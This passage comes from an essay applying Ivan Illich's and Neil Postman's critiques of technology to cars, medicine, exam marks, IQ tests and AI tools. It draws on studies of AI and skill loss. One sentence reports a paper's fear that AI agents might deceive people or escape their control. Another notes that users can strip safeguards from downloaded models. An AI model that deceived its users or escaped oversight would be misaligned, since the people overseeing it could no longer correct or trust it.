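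Later estimates range from slightly below Illich's figure to about the speed of a bicycle. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who developed the argument with Jean Robert in two French books of the 1970s, put the average French driver's speed at about seven kilometres an hour (4.3 mph). In a 2004 study of Canberra, the Australian geographer Paul Tranter found that many cars were about as fast as a bicycle, and that expensive cars were slower than cheap ones. The person who posted a copy of *Social ideology of the motorcar* (2002) online thought that higher wages and cheaper motoring had made cars somewhat faster since Illich wrote, but probably still slower than bicycles. They gave no calculation.

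An average also hides who gains. Suppose two people each drive 10,000 miles a year at 25 miles an hour, and each spends $8,000 on the car. They could instead cycle at 10 miles an hour for 10 cents a mile.

| | Low earner | High earner |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour after tax | $12 | $60 |
| Hours driving | 400 | 400 |
| Hours working to pay for the car | 667 | 133 |
| Effective speed by car (mph) | 9.4 | 18.8 |
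| Effective speed by bicycle (mph) | 9.2 | 9.8 |

The car nearly doubles the high earner's speed and does almost nothing for the low earner. If the government builds faster roads and both drive at 50 miles an hour, the high earner's effective speed rises from 18.8 to 30, but the low earner's rises only from 9.4 to 11.5. The low earner's effective speed could never exceed 15 miles an hour, even in a car that arrived instantly, because each mile costs 80 cents and he earns $12 an hour. This supports Illich's claim that speed mostly benefits people who already earn high wages, without relying on his doubtful total.

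It still makes sense for the low earner to drive. Much of the $8,000 goes on the purchase, insurance and tax, which he pays however little he drives. If an extra mile costs him 30 cents, his effective speed for that mile is 15.4 miles an hour, well above the bicycle's. Once he owns the car, driving is faster for almost every trip, even though owning it has gained him very little.

A larger problem is that the formula treats every mile as a benefit. The family in the first section drives 10 miles for bread that it used to buy three miles away. At an effective 10 miles an hour, the trip takes an hour each way, while a bicycle at 9 miles an hour would have covered the old distance in 20 minutes. But a nurse who can take a much better job across the county may think the extra miles well worth the money. An accurate comparison would count the places people want to reach and how long it takes to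 get there.

Illich also claimed, on what he admitted was limited information, that people everywhere began to run short of time once some vehicle in their society exceeded 15 miles an hour. In the 1970s the transport analyst Yacov Zahavi found that people in very different cities spent roughly similar amounts of time travelling, often a little over an hour a day. David Metz reported in 2008 that the average in Britain had stayed near an hour for decades while people travelled farther. Contrary to Illich's claim, faster transport doesn't seem to have taken up more of the day, but it hasn't saved much time either.

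### When an institution takes away what it was meant to provide

Illich called this sort of failure counterproductivity. An institution is counterproductive when using it deprives society of the thing it exists to provide, as when traffic makes it harder to get around. In *Medical Nemesis*, he separates this from two more familiar problems. One is what economists call declining marginal utility, as when a driver pays more for each extra mile and enjoys it less. The other is what they call an externality, a harm that falls on someone else, as when the driver's exhaust makes a pedestrian cough.

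The explanation depends on the difference between what people do for themselves and what institutions do for them. People learn by watching and trying as well as from teachers, and they travel on foot as well as by vehicle. Official statistics count graduates and passenger-miles but not informal learning or walking. Suppose schools teach people more each year, but what people learn on their own falls by a larger amount. The statistics would then show progress even though people knew less overall.

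This could happen, but someone has to measure both parts to know whether it has, and Illich seldom does. Some of his cases are also ordinary externalities. Drivers in a jam delay one another, and a charge can reduce the delay. When Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and queues shortened. A charge does less for people whose local shops have already moved to the edge of town, so the stronger examples of counterproductivity are those in which people have lost the alternative to the tool.

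### Does medicine make people ill?

*Medical Nemesis* appeared in 1974 and, as *Medical Nemesis 40 years on* recalls, opened by calling the medical establishment a major threat to health. In *Medical Nemesis*, Illich describes three kinds of "iatrogenesis", or harm that medicine causes:

- Clinical iatrogenesis is injury from treatment, such as infections and the side effects of drugs.
- Social iatrogenesis comes from the way society organises medicine, which encourages people to depend on professionals and treats sickness caused by bad work or bad housing as a private medical problem.
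- Cultural iatrogenesis is the loss of people's ability to cope with pain, weakness and death in their own way.

Illich reports that one in five patients at a typical research hospital acquired an illness from their treatment, and that one in thirty of these cases was fatal. That is one death for every 150 admissions. The danger was real, though research hospitals admit unusually sick patients.

Illich also argued that doctors deserved little credit for longer lives. Nearly 90 per cent of the fall in children's deaths from scarlet fever, diphtheria, whooping cough and measles between 1860 and 1965 came before antibiotics and widespread immunisation. Tuberculosis in New York had also declined greatly before anyone had a drug for it. (He gives the death rate in 1812 as over 700 per 10,000, but he almost certainly meant per 100,000, since otherwise the disease would have killed 7 per cent of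 the city every year.) Historians still argue over how much of the decline came from better food and how much from clean water and drains, but many agree that hospital treatment played a small part before the 1930s.

Illich's case is weaker than it looks even for this period, because he doesn't count vaccination needles or condoms as "medical equipment". He thinks they belong to ordinary culture once laymen can use them. This excludes several of medicine's greatest successes from the comparison.

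Evidence from the following decades counted against Illich's claim that treatment never significantly raises life expectancy. American life expectancy rose from about 73 years in 1975 to about 79 in 2024. Some of the gain came from less smoking, but a team led by the epidemiologist Earl Ford estimated in 2007 that medical treatment explained nearly half of the fall in coronary deaths between 1980 and 2000. Illich had also said that drugs for high blood pressure would do most patients more harm than good. But in 1979 a large American trial reported 17 per cent fewer deaths over five years among people given systematic treatment than among those referred to their usual doctors.

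The modest version of Illich's thesis, that rich countries have passed the point where more care brings more health, has better evidence behind it. Between 1974 and 1982 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned families to different insurance plans. People who had to pay a large share of their bills used roughly 30 per cent less care than people who got it free, but on average they were hardly any less healthy, with the important exception of poor people with high blood pressure. Later, American doctors prescribed opioid painkillers so freely that they helped to start an epidemic of addiction, and overdoses contributed to a fall in national life expectancy after 2014. *A Wrong Diagnosis*, by Vladeck, dismissed *Medical Nemesis* as "profoundly worthless", which is too harsh because Illich had warned of this kind of harm in the book.

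Life expectancy can't settle the argument about social and cultural harm or, as Navarro (1975) pointed out in *The Industrialization of Fetishism or the Fetishism of Industrialization*, the argument for medicine. Most illness in rich countries is chronic, and much of what doctors and nurses do is reduce pain and disability. A hip replacement, for example, may let a woman climb the stairs even if it adds nothing to her lifespan. Illich neglected this kind of care because he judged medicine by whether it cured people.

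### Tools or capital?

Navarro, a health policy scholar at Johns Hopkins, also thought Illich had blamed the wrong thing. Illich held that industrial societies grow alike whatever their politics, so Moscow would have the same troubles as Houston. Navarro argued that people depend on medicine mainly because of needs that capitalism creates, not because bureaucrats manipulate them. He noted that Illich's remedies, such as ending medical licensing and making individuals responsible for their own health, resembled those of the free-market economist Milton Friedman.

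The economist Herbert Gintis had made a similar argument about schools in 1972. Illich thought schools trained people to be consumers. Gintis answered that schools prepare children for workplaces where they will take orders, and that people look for satisfaction in buying things because they have little control over their work. Abolishing compulsory school would leave the workplace as it was. The Marxist economist Harry Cleaver, in *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, was more sympathetic to Illich. He thought Illich's criticism of industrialism resembled the Marxist criticism of capitalism, and that the two sides had enough in common to talk.

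The Soviet Union is good evidence for Illich's explanation. It abolished private capital and still built polluting factories, compulsory schools and large hospitals, and life expectancy there stagnated from the 1960s. Changing who owns a tool is clearly not enough to stop it working against its users. But the opioid epidemic fits Navarro's explanation better. A company made a fortune by aggressively marketing one of the painkillers in the United States, while most other rich countries had similar drugs and far fewer deaths. The two explanations are compatible, since a tool may be dangerous beyond a certain scale and the profit motive may push it past that scale. Illich went too far when he wrote that counterproductivity was fundamentally not due to class exploitation.

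### Limits set by politics and law

Illich wanted societies to decide how powerful their tools should be, just as they decide other questions of justice. Experts could report that a tool threatened one of the balances on which life depends, which he called "counterfoil research". But he didn't think experts could say how much people should put up with, so citizens would have to set the limits through elections, legislation and lawsuits. He admired the common law because it treats a citizen and a corporation as equals in court, and he noted that most constitutions don't prevent a legislature from capping productivity or speed.

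Illich saw that voters wouldn't ask for such limits in normal times. People in industrial countries said "I want to get an education" instead of "I want to learn", and so could hardly imagine asking for anything but more schools. He expected a sudden crisis, comparable to the Wall Street Crash, to destroy confidence in the big institutions, and he wanted small groups to have their proposals ready. The crisis did not come, and neither did the famine he predicted when he wrote that feeding the hungry would "escalate starvation by 1985".

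Smaller limits have not required a societal crash. In 2023 Wales lowered the normal speed limit in built-up areas to 20 miles an hour, close to what Illich had in mind. More than 450,000 people signed a petition against it. In the first year, casualties on the affected roads fell by roughly a quarter, and the government then let councils restore the old limit on some of them. Illich hoped for much this kind of temporary, contested agreement, but for whole countries rather than just residential streets.

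Illich says less about rivals who refuse to limit themselves. He cited Vietnam, where he believed a people "organized around bicycle speed" had resisted a hyperindustrial army. The North Vietnamese did move supplies by bicycle, but they also had Soviet missiles, tanks and thousands of lorries. If Dafoe is right about military competition, a country that kept to bicycle speeds would need allies that did not limit themselves in this way.

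### From tools to systems

Late in life Illich thought that *Tools for Conviviality* described a world that was disappearing. In his conversations with Cayley, published as *The Rivers North of the Future*, he said that an age of tools had lasted since about the twelfth century and was giving way to an age of systems. A system includes its user as one of its parts, while a tool remains separate from the person using it. A carpenter, for example, picks up a hammer for his own purpose and can put it down again.

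Satellite navigation is a later example. A driver who follows the route on her phone also helps supply the service, because the phone sends her speed to a company that uses it to route other drivers. Illich worried more about how such arrangements change the way people see themselves. When a doctor tells a pregnant woman that her baby has a one in 200 chance of a disorder, the number describes a large group of women, but Illich thought she would begin to see herself and her child as a set of risks to manage.

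If Illich was right, his earlier remedy may not work. It needed citizens who could stand back from their tools and decide how much power to allow them, and people who have become parts of a system may be unable to do that. But he probably overstated the break between tools and systems. The telephone network he praised in 1973 was already a system, with exchanges, standards and millions of subscribers who were useful to one another only because they had all joined. Hospitals and schools had made patients and pupils parts of a system long before computers. People can also still step outside some systems, as the driver does when she ignores the phone and takes the road she knows.

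## Does AI meet Illich's tests for a good tool?

Illich never used a chatbot, but his conditions for a convivial tool are specific enough to apply to AI, once we restate them as questions about the people who use it:

- Can they use it when they like, for purposes they choose?
- Can they inspect it and change it?
- Can they learn it without a certificate?
- Can they decline it without a penalty?
- Can they still manage without it?

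The question of whether users can inspect and change a tool comes more from Illich's readers than from Illich. According to Quinton and Stefani, in *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, the computer pioneer Lee Felsenstein drew on him in the 1970s when he called for machines that ordinary people could understand and repair. But Quinton and Stefani also note that the telephone network Illich praised was a closed system that callers couldn't reprogram. They ask whether Illich was wrong, or whether a closed tool can be convivial if it does one simple thing. The second answer seems better. A caller had little reason to inspect the telephone exchange, because it carried whatever she said. A chatbot composes its answers, and its owner can influence what they contain, so its users have more reason to inspect it.

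### Vetter's matrix

The best-known attempt to turn conviviality into a test is a matrix that Andrea Vetter published in 2018, after studying German groups that built things like open-source cargo bikes and composting toilets. Meyers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*, explains how it works. Vetter assesses a technology on five dimensions:

- relatedness, or what it does to relations between people
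- access, or who can make it and use it
- adaptability, or how far people can alter it and use it independently
- bio-interaction, or how it affects living things
- appropriateness, or whether it makes sense in a particular place

She applies each dimension to four levels: materials, production, use and infrastructure. This gives 20 squares. Each contains pairs of opposites, such as "usable by an elite" and "usable by anyone", and the assessor decides which description in each pair fits better.

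Meyers tried the matrix on machine learning that predicts when factory equipment will need repair. This is a favourable case, because early repairs can prevent leaks and waste. She still found that workers often can't tell why the system has raised an alarm, that the electronics depend on mining and use a lot of energy, and that many firms rent computing from a few large companies because of the quantity of data. She didn't conclude that a convivial society must do without machine learning, since Illich accepted some tools that failed his conditions. She suggested open-source software, community-run servers and democratic decisions at work about whether to use such systems.

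The matrix is useful as a checklist, but it gives no method for weighing one square against another. It also separates composting toilets from computers better than it separates one AI system from another, because all digital devices need mined metals and chips from a handful of factories, and so fail many of the same squares. Meyers herself notes that if the matrix is read strictly, perhaps no digital technology would count as convivial. The five questions above concentrate on use, where AI systems differ most, and leave out the mines and power stations that Illich would have counted.

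### Three ways of using AI

The answers depend on who controls the system. The table compares an *open-weight* model, a subscription chatbot, and an agent that an employer has introduced. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that other people can download and run it. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision.

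| Can people… | Open-weight model on their own computer | Subscription chatbot | Agent deployed by an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| use it when and as they choose? | Yes, if their hardware can run it | Mostly, but the company sets the price and rules and can withdraw it | The employer decides |
| inspect and change it? | They can retrain it, but the parameters explain little | They can change only its settings | Rarely |
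| learn it without a certificate? | Yes, though installing it takes some skill | Yes | Usually |
| decline it without a penalty? | Yes | Yes, unless a school or employer expects them to use it | Often not |
| still manage without it? | If they keep practising | If they keep practising | If the employer keeps enough people who can do the work |

The local model does best on Illich's tests. In *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, Brake describes running programs on a $100 computer in his attic, which he considers the nearest digital equivalent of a hand tool. Nobody can force an upgrade on him or shut the service down. He thinks generative AI would have to move in this direction to become convivial, toward narrower systems that ordinary users can understand and modify.

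But the models that people can run at home aren't the most capable ones. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which The Next Web reported has a trillion parameters. With the same compression it needs 500 gigabytes, more than 15 times the 32 gigabytes of memory in a good laptop. Anyone may download it, but few people own a machine that can run it. A university or a public library could run it for its members, who would then depend on that institution instead of a distant company.

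Openness also conflicts with Illich's wish for citizens to limit the power of their tools. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. Equal access would not make a model convivial if it could help someone make a weapon.

A subscription chatbot is easier to use than a downloaded model, but its users have less control over it. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026 because of US export controls, customers lost access overnight, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

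The employer's agent does worst on these tests. In *Convivial Fabrication*, Batra, Zunder and colleagues (2026) cite a precedent, the historian David Noble's account of computer-controlled machine tools, whose designers meant to shift control from skilled machinists to managers. An agent that processes insurance claims could likewise take control from the clerks who used to judge them. Quinton and Stefani think workplace systems could be different. They want workers to be able to stop an automated process, undo its steps, find out why it took them, and disconnect the whole system without harm to themselves or the public. The system would also keep a record of how to do each task, so that staff could learn from it. This resembles Winner's proposal to disconnect parts of a system for a while. A firm could disconnect the agent only if it still had enough clerks to process claims without it.

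The answer to the last question is the same in the first two columns of the table. Someone who relies on a model they run at home can forget how to write as easily as someone who pays for a monthly subscription. Illich thought some tools did harm no matter who owned them, and dependence on AI may be a harm of this kind.

### Tools, agents and relationships

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) use Illich to argue that AI can be convivial as a tool but not as an agent that reduces people's autonomy. They define "tool AI" as specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold. "Agentic AI" makes decisions on people's behalf. They fear that agents might deceive people or escape their control, so they also support a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio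 and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

That fear is a good reason for caution about agents, but the distinction doesn't match Illich's. His main example of a radical monopoly was the car, which makes no decisions. A man with severe arthritis who tells an agent to fill in his tax return may be freer than he was when he had to ask his son. Illich's tests are whether the agent serves the user's purposes and whether the user can refuse it. The arthritic man's agent passes both, but the same software may fail both when the insurance clerk uses it.

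Competition is a further obstacle. If agents save more labour than tools do, a company that restricts itself to tools will have higher costs than its rivals, as in the game between two firms described earlier. O'Neill and colleagues want to remove this pressure by changing who owns AI companies and what they are for. They suggest turning the core laboratories into non-profits, or creating an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. These reforms fit the problem better than asking each company to restrain itself, but they are a much larger political task than choosing a type of software.

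Calvo and Peters (2025), in *Convivial Conversational Agents*, accept that some agents will come into use and ask how to design them well. They work on dementia care, which is severely short of staff. One care programme needs a case officer for every 40 patients. At that ratio, Britain would need about 25,000 officers for its nearly one million people with dementia. A conversational agent could do regular check-ups or answer urgent questions at night, but it might displace conversations with relatives and nurses. If a daughter rings her father every evening to remind him to take his pills and an agent takes over the reminders, both may welcome the change, and she may gradually stop ringing.

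Illich's conditions could miss this, because they mostly concern the person who uses the tool, and the father uses the agent freely. Calvo and Peters therefore want designers to study relationships as well as users. They propose starting with questionnaires that psychologists already use to measure autonomy (acting willingly) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). As an example of a better design, they describe voice-assistant exercises that people with early dementia and their carers do together. They admit that individuals answer the questionnaires about themselves, so the results may not reveal damage to a whole family. They also accept that in some settings the best way to protect relationships is to leave AI out.

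### Does AI spread competence or replace it?

Brake presents both sides of this disagreement before taking one. In AI's favour, somebody who has never learned to program can now describe an idea and get a working program. Illich might have welcomed part of this, since he resented how professions made people depend on them. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer, for example, can ask a chatbot what her lease means. Against this, Brake compares generative AI to a factory where people put in raw material and wait for the product. Users miss the skill they would have gained by struggling with the task, and any skill they already had may fade.

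The two sides mean partly different things by competence, one getting a job done and the other knowing how to do it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured both. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned some students an agent that edited the code directly and others a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that the students with the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves.

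The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, and the beginners among them did as well as the experts. But they scored more than 0.8 of a standard deviation lower on questions about their own code, which is a large gap. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The students who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The experiment compared two ways of using AI and had no group without it, so it can't show how either compares with working without AI. The results give some support to the preference for tools over agents.

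In this experiment, then, the agent helped more people produce a web page but not understand one. People often don't need to understand what they make or use. Most people who made telephone calls in 1973 had no idea how an exchange worked. But they do need to understand it when they have to find a mistake or when the tool stops working.

Users may not choose the version that teaches them more. The students who used the agent knew they understood less, and students still preferred agents for their speed and ease. Illich's drivers made a similar choice when they drove despite disliking cars.

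### Learning with AI

In the largest experiment on this question, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about a thousand students at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such evidence, reports that students with a basic version of the tutor did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. Bastani's team also tested a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. Students who used it did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had no AI.

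Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

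How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Twelve relied on it to write or repair their code, and their average scores were below 40 per cent. Another twelve asked it to explain things and averaged 65 per cent or more. But the programmers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones may have learned more in any case. Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In one pilot, 35 per cent of the people told to work without it used it anyway, as did about a quarter in a second pilot with stricter warnings. They were paid a flat fee and had reason to save effort, so their use of it shows that it was tempting, not that they couldn't work without it.

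AI can also build skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects* describes a trial in which 968 participants practised responding to other people with empathy. They did the work themselves while an AI assessed and coached them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compares three ways of setting up the same model for 54 people learning to program. Participants learned most, whether their starting scores were high or low, when they had a place to write and test code and an assistant that didn't give complete solutions. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the most effective set-up was the one the paper proposes, so the result needs repeating.

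These results make it hard to say whether a given model is convivial. The same model can teach people or do their work for them, depending on how a company sets it up and what its users ask for. A company that charges for quick answers has little reason to offer hints instead.

### When experts stop practising

The best-known evidence that AI may cause people to lose a skill, rather than fail to acquire one, comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before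 (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. If the centres sent younger patients to the rooms without AI after introducing it, doctors there would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill was the same. The computer scientist Venet Osmani gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. Since one study found a worrying drop in detection and another found no change in skill, skill loss among experts is plausible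 but not established.

Even if the loss is real, patients may gain overall. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, where AI helped doctors at every skill level find more adenomas while they were using it. No randomised trial has yet shown that this leads to fewer cancers.

An invented example shows how a real loss of skill could make AI hard to give up. Suppose that doctors in some hospital find adenomas in 34 per cent of procedures with AI, and that their rate without it falls from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, as in Poland. If they use AI in a share *p* of procedures, their overall rate is

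34*p* + 22.4(1 − *p*)

This is higher than the old 28.4 per cent only if *p* is above about 0.52. A hospital that used AI for a third of its patients would find fewer adenomas than before it bought the system. Its managers could stop using AI and wait for the doctors' skill to recover, if it does. Or they could use AI for everyone, which would improve results at once but remove the doctors' last opportunity to practise without it.

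### Would this be a radical monopoly?

Lost skill could help give AI a radical monopoly by weakening the main alternative, which is often a person's own ability. But none of the experiments shows this has happened. The programmers who did badly on the quiz could still have learned the library from its manual, as the other group did. The Polish doctors went on doing colonoscopies without AI. If one person forgets how to do something, others can still do it and teach it. The alternative disappears for everybody only when courses close, junior posts vanish, and institutions assume that everyone has AI.

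Programming may be the place to look for early signs. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which developers compared their work with and without AI. They felt they had less control over the design of their code, but said they fixed bugs and solved hard problems on their own about as often as before. The biggest change was that they searched manuals and forums much less, and they also talked through problems with colleagues less. This matters for people who don't use AI, because programmers used to post their questions on public sites such as Stack Overflow, where others could find the answers for years. New questions there have fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A programmer who avoids AI today may be as skilled as ever and still be worse off than in 2020 because fewer people are writing the answers she needs, much as people who walked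 were worse off after everyone else bought a car.

For sign language, the alternative to an AI tool is another person. Companies such as Signapse offer software that turns text into signing by an animated figure. Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, argue that such tools could acquire a radical monopoly. Public bodies might buy the software instead of paying interpreters, and hearing people would have even less reason to learn to sign. Deaf people might also simplify their signing so that a machine can recognise it. One widely used British training dataset shows hearing interpreters signing formally for television, whereas an older one shows deaf people from different regions chatting.

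Seron and Fynes call this outcome very likely, but they have no data from deaf users, and they accept that their argument doesn't settle whether such tools could ever support deaf people's autonomy. The effect probably depends on where people use the tools. A signing avatar that announces a late platform change at a railway station replaces nobody, because no interpreter was there before. In a hospital, the same software could replace an interpreter whom a patient needs in order to understand a diagnosis. The monopoly would become radical if deaf people found it harder to get an interpreter than they do now. Researchers could check this by tracking waiting times and the number of people training as interpreters.

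Seron and Fynes also describe Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who look through the phone's camera and describe what they see. The app has added an AI that does the same, but users can still choose a volunteer. That choice will last only as long as enough volunteers stay, and they may leave if most users come to prefer the AI.

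## What happens when numbers replace judgement?

When a hospital replaces an interpreter with signing software, the change is easy to see. In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) worried more about less visible replacements. Exam marks, IQ scores and opinion polls have all replaced human judgement, but few people think of them as technology.

### Three kinds of culture

Postman sorts societies into three types by how much authority they give their tools. In a *tool-using culture*, people invent tools to solve practical problems or to serve their religion, art and politics, and their beliefs limit how the tools may be used. This can be true even of a culture with many machines. Medieval Europe had windmills, paper mills and eyeglasses, but Pope Innocent II forbade Christians to use the crossbow against one another. In a *technocracy*, tools become central, and custom and religion have to give way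 to them but still compete with them. Postman's example is nineteenth-century America, where Mark Twain wrote lovingly about both cotton mills and Huckleberry Finn's raft. In a *technopoly*, nobody bans the older ways of thinking, but they become "invisible and therefore irrelevant", because words such as "truth" and "intelligence" have taken on technical meanings.

The first transition began with inventions whose makers did not mean to harm religion. Benedictine monks wanted clocks to regulate their prayers, and merchants later used them to regulate work. Astronomers with telescopes showed that the earth was not the centre of the universe, and people began to look to one authority for facts and another for morals. Francis Bacon then argued that knowledge should improve human life through invention, and by the late eighteenth century English factory owners were putting his idea into practice.

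Postman tentatively dates the second transition to hearings on American railway freight rates in 1910. The lawyer Louis Brandeis argued that the railways could raise wages without raising rates if they adopted Frederick Taylor's methods. Taylor had designed these for factories, but admirers soon tried them in schools, churches and homes. Postman thinks Americans were willing to use the methods because they liked novelty, businessmen were quick to exploit inventions, the inventions plainly worked, and thinkers from Darwin to Freud had shaken people's confidence in older beliefs.

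The stages are too neat. Christian armies went on using crossbows for centuries after the pope's ban, and religion had not become invisible in America by 1992, when about seven in ten adults told Gallup they belonged to a church or synagogue. The three types describe particular activities better than whole countries. In 1992, for example, American schools relied heavily on test scores, while juries still listened to arguments.

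### Deciding what to ignore

Postman thinks a society becomes a technopoly when its institutions can no longer filter information. A judge filters information by keeping hearsay from the jury, and a university does so by offering no course in astrology. Postman's own family, loyal Democrats, dismissed whatever Republicans said as rubbish. Printing strained these filters, but Europeans had two centuries to adapt, partly by founding schools. England had 34 schools in 1480 and 444 by 1660. From the 1840s the telegraph brought distant news faster than people could find a use for it, and photography, broadcasting and computers added more.

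As the old institutions weakened, Americans turned to bureaucracy, specialised experts, and tools such as tests and standard forms. A form reduces information by leaving out everything about a case that doesn't fit its boxes. But somebody then has to file, count and compare the forms, which creates more information to manage.

Postman liked to test his colleagues' credulity by telling them about an invented study in which people lost weight by eating chocolate éclairs. About two-thirds believed him, or at least didn't wholly disbelieve him. But most people trust a colleague who tells them what is in the newspaper, and Postman had no figures for how credulous people were before the telegraph. He also judges information filters mainly by whether they give people a coherent picture of the world. It matters just as much whether they let the truth through, and his family's filter would have kept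 out true statements made by Republicans.

### William Farish and the exam mark

Postman uses the term "invisible technologies" for procedures that work like machines but don't look like them. They include statistics, the number zero and the fifteen-week university course, and Ellul would have called most of them techniques. Postman's central example is the exam mark. He says William Farish, a Cambridge tutor, was the first person to have students' papers marked, in 1792. Postman argues that once people could put a number on the quality of a thought, they could imagine putting one on mercy, beauty or sanity.

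The evidence that Farish was first is thin. The education blogger Cormier, drawing on the historian Christopher Stray, traced the claim to its origin. Postman took it from a 1979 article by Keith Hoskin, who took it from a 1967 history of engineering at Cambridge. Of the sources that history gives for Farish, only an 1837 obituary mentions marks, crediting him with introducing "the system of classifying the candidates" by the number of marks they obtained. This is reasonable evidence that he brought marks to Cambridge, but the sentence gives no date and doesn't rule out earlier use elsewhere.

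Teachers had graded students before. In 1785 Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, sorted his students into four classes, from *optimi* (best) to *pejores* (worse). The Saturday Evening Post's *The Origin of Grades in American Schools* (2024) calls this almost certainly the first documented grading system in American education, but adds that Cambridge examiners were already grading oral exams.

Historians disagree on when written exams began. Starkey (2016), in *Thoughts on exams*, dates the first Cambridge paper to 1800, while Wonkhe dates the first evidence of a written exam to 1702, at Trinity College, Cambridge. Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things, such as college exams or printed papers. Musgrave, summarising Stray's research in *when tests changed*, reports that Cambridge examiners were dictating questions for written answers by the 1770s, so Farish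 could well have had papers to mark in 1792.

The story that Farish invented marks so he could teach more students and earn more money didn't come from Postman. Mental Floss' *How Come You Never Got an "E" in School?* repeated it and later published a correction from a reader, who traced it to the radio host Thom Hartmann and thought it was largely made up.

Postman's more important claim is that marks change what people think learning is. Something like this happened at Cambridge. According to Musgrave, candidates once had to defend a thesis aloud, in Latin, against any graduate who cared to challenge them. By the early 1800s they were silently solving mathematical problems, and the university ranked them by their marks. But marks were partly a result of this change, which had other causes, including the growing importance of mathematics, rising student numbers and impatience with favouritism.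 Farish did not introduce competition either, because Cambridge had published lists of its best candidates in order of merit since the 1740s.

An experiment published in 1988 by the Israeli psychologist Ruth Butler supports Postman better than the history of Cambridge does. Butler gave some schoolchildren written comments on their work, others marks, and others both. The children who got only comments stayed interested and did better on later tasks than those who got marks. Adding comments to the marks didn't help much. The marks seem to have drawn the children's attention from the work to their own standing.

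### The score and the ability

In the years before Postman wrote, an American company sold a $1,500 machine called HAGOTH that supposedly detected lies over the telephone. It measured stress in the caller's voice and showed green lights if it found little, "hence truthfulness". The machine worked only if telling the truth meant speaking calmly. Postman thought intelligence tests relied on the same trick.

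His argument comes largely from *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. The word "intelligence" covers many different abilities, but testers treat it as one thing inside the head, give that thing a number, and rank people by it. Because the number looks objective, people forget that somebody chose the definition. The psychologist Edwin Boring stated that definition openly in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Lewis Terman, who promoted IQ tests in America, estimated scores for the dead, giving Francis Galton more than 200 and Copernicus between 100 and 110.

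Postman goes too far when he says that people who give IQ tests "quite literally do not know what they are doing". IQ scores predict school results moderately well. A number can also be useful when it combines several different things, as a cost-of-living index does. The danger is greater when an institution makes a decision from the score alone instead of treating it as one piece of evidence.

Florida let an IQ score replace judgement in deciding whom it could execute. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with an intellectual disability. Florida required a prisoner to have an IQ score of 70 or below before he could present other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71, so the courts didn't consider his school records or his family's testimony. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck the rule down, because a score of 71 indicates an IQ somewhere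 between about 66 and 76. Postman thought experts wanted the public to believe that a score reveals a person's true nature, but the American Psychological Association supported Hall and insisted that it doesn't.

Nobody had to cheat for the Florida rule to go wrong. Goodhart's law, by contrast, describes what happens when people start treating the number as a target.

### The poll and the public

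Postman attended a retreat where 23 Democratic congressmen met to discuss America's future. Eight of the ten consultants were pollsters. The congressmen had ideas of their own but gave them little weight once they heard what the "trends" were. None of them asked how the pollsters had worded their questions.

The wording of a poll question can greatly affect the answers. In an American experiment published in 1941, 54 per cent of people with an opinion said the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75 per cent said no when asked whether it should "allow" them. Postman also complains that pollsters rarely report what people know about a subject. He illustrates this with made-up figures about Americans who can't find Nicaragua on a map, though real figures were available. Around 1980, researchers in Cincinnati reported that about a third of people gave an opinion on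 a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist.

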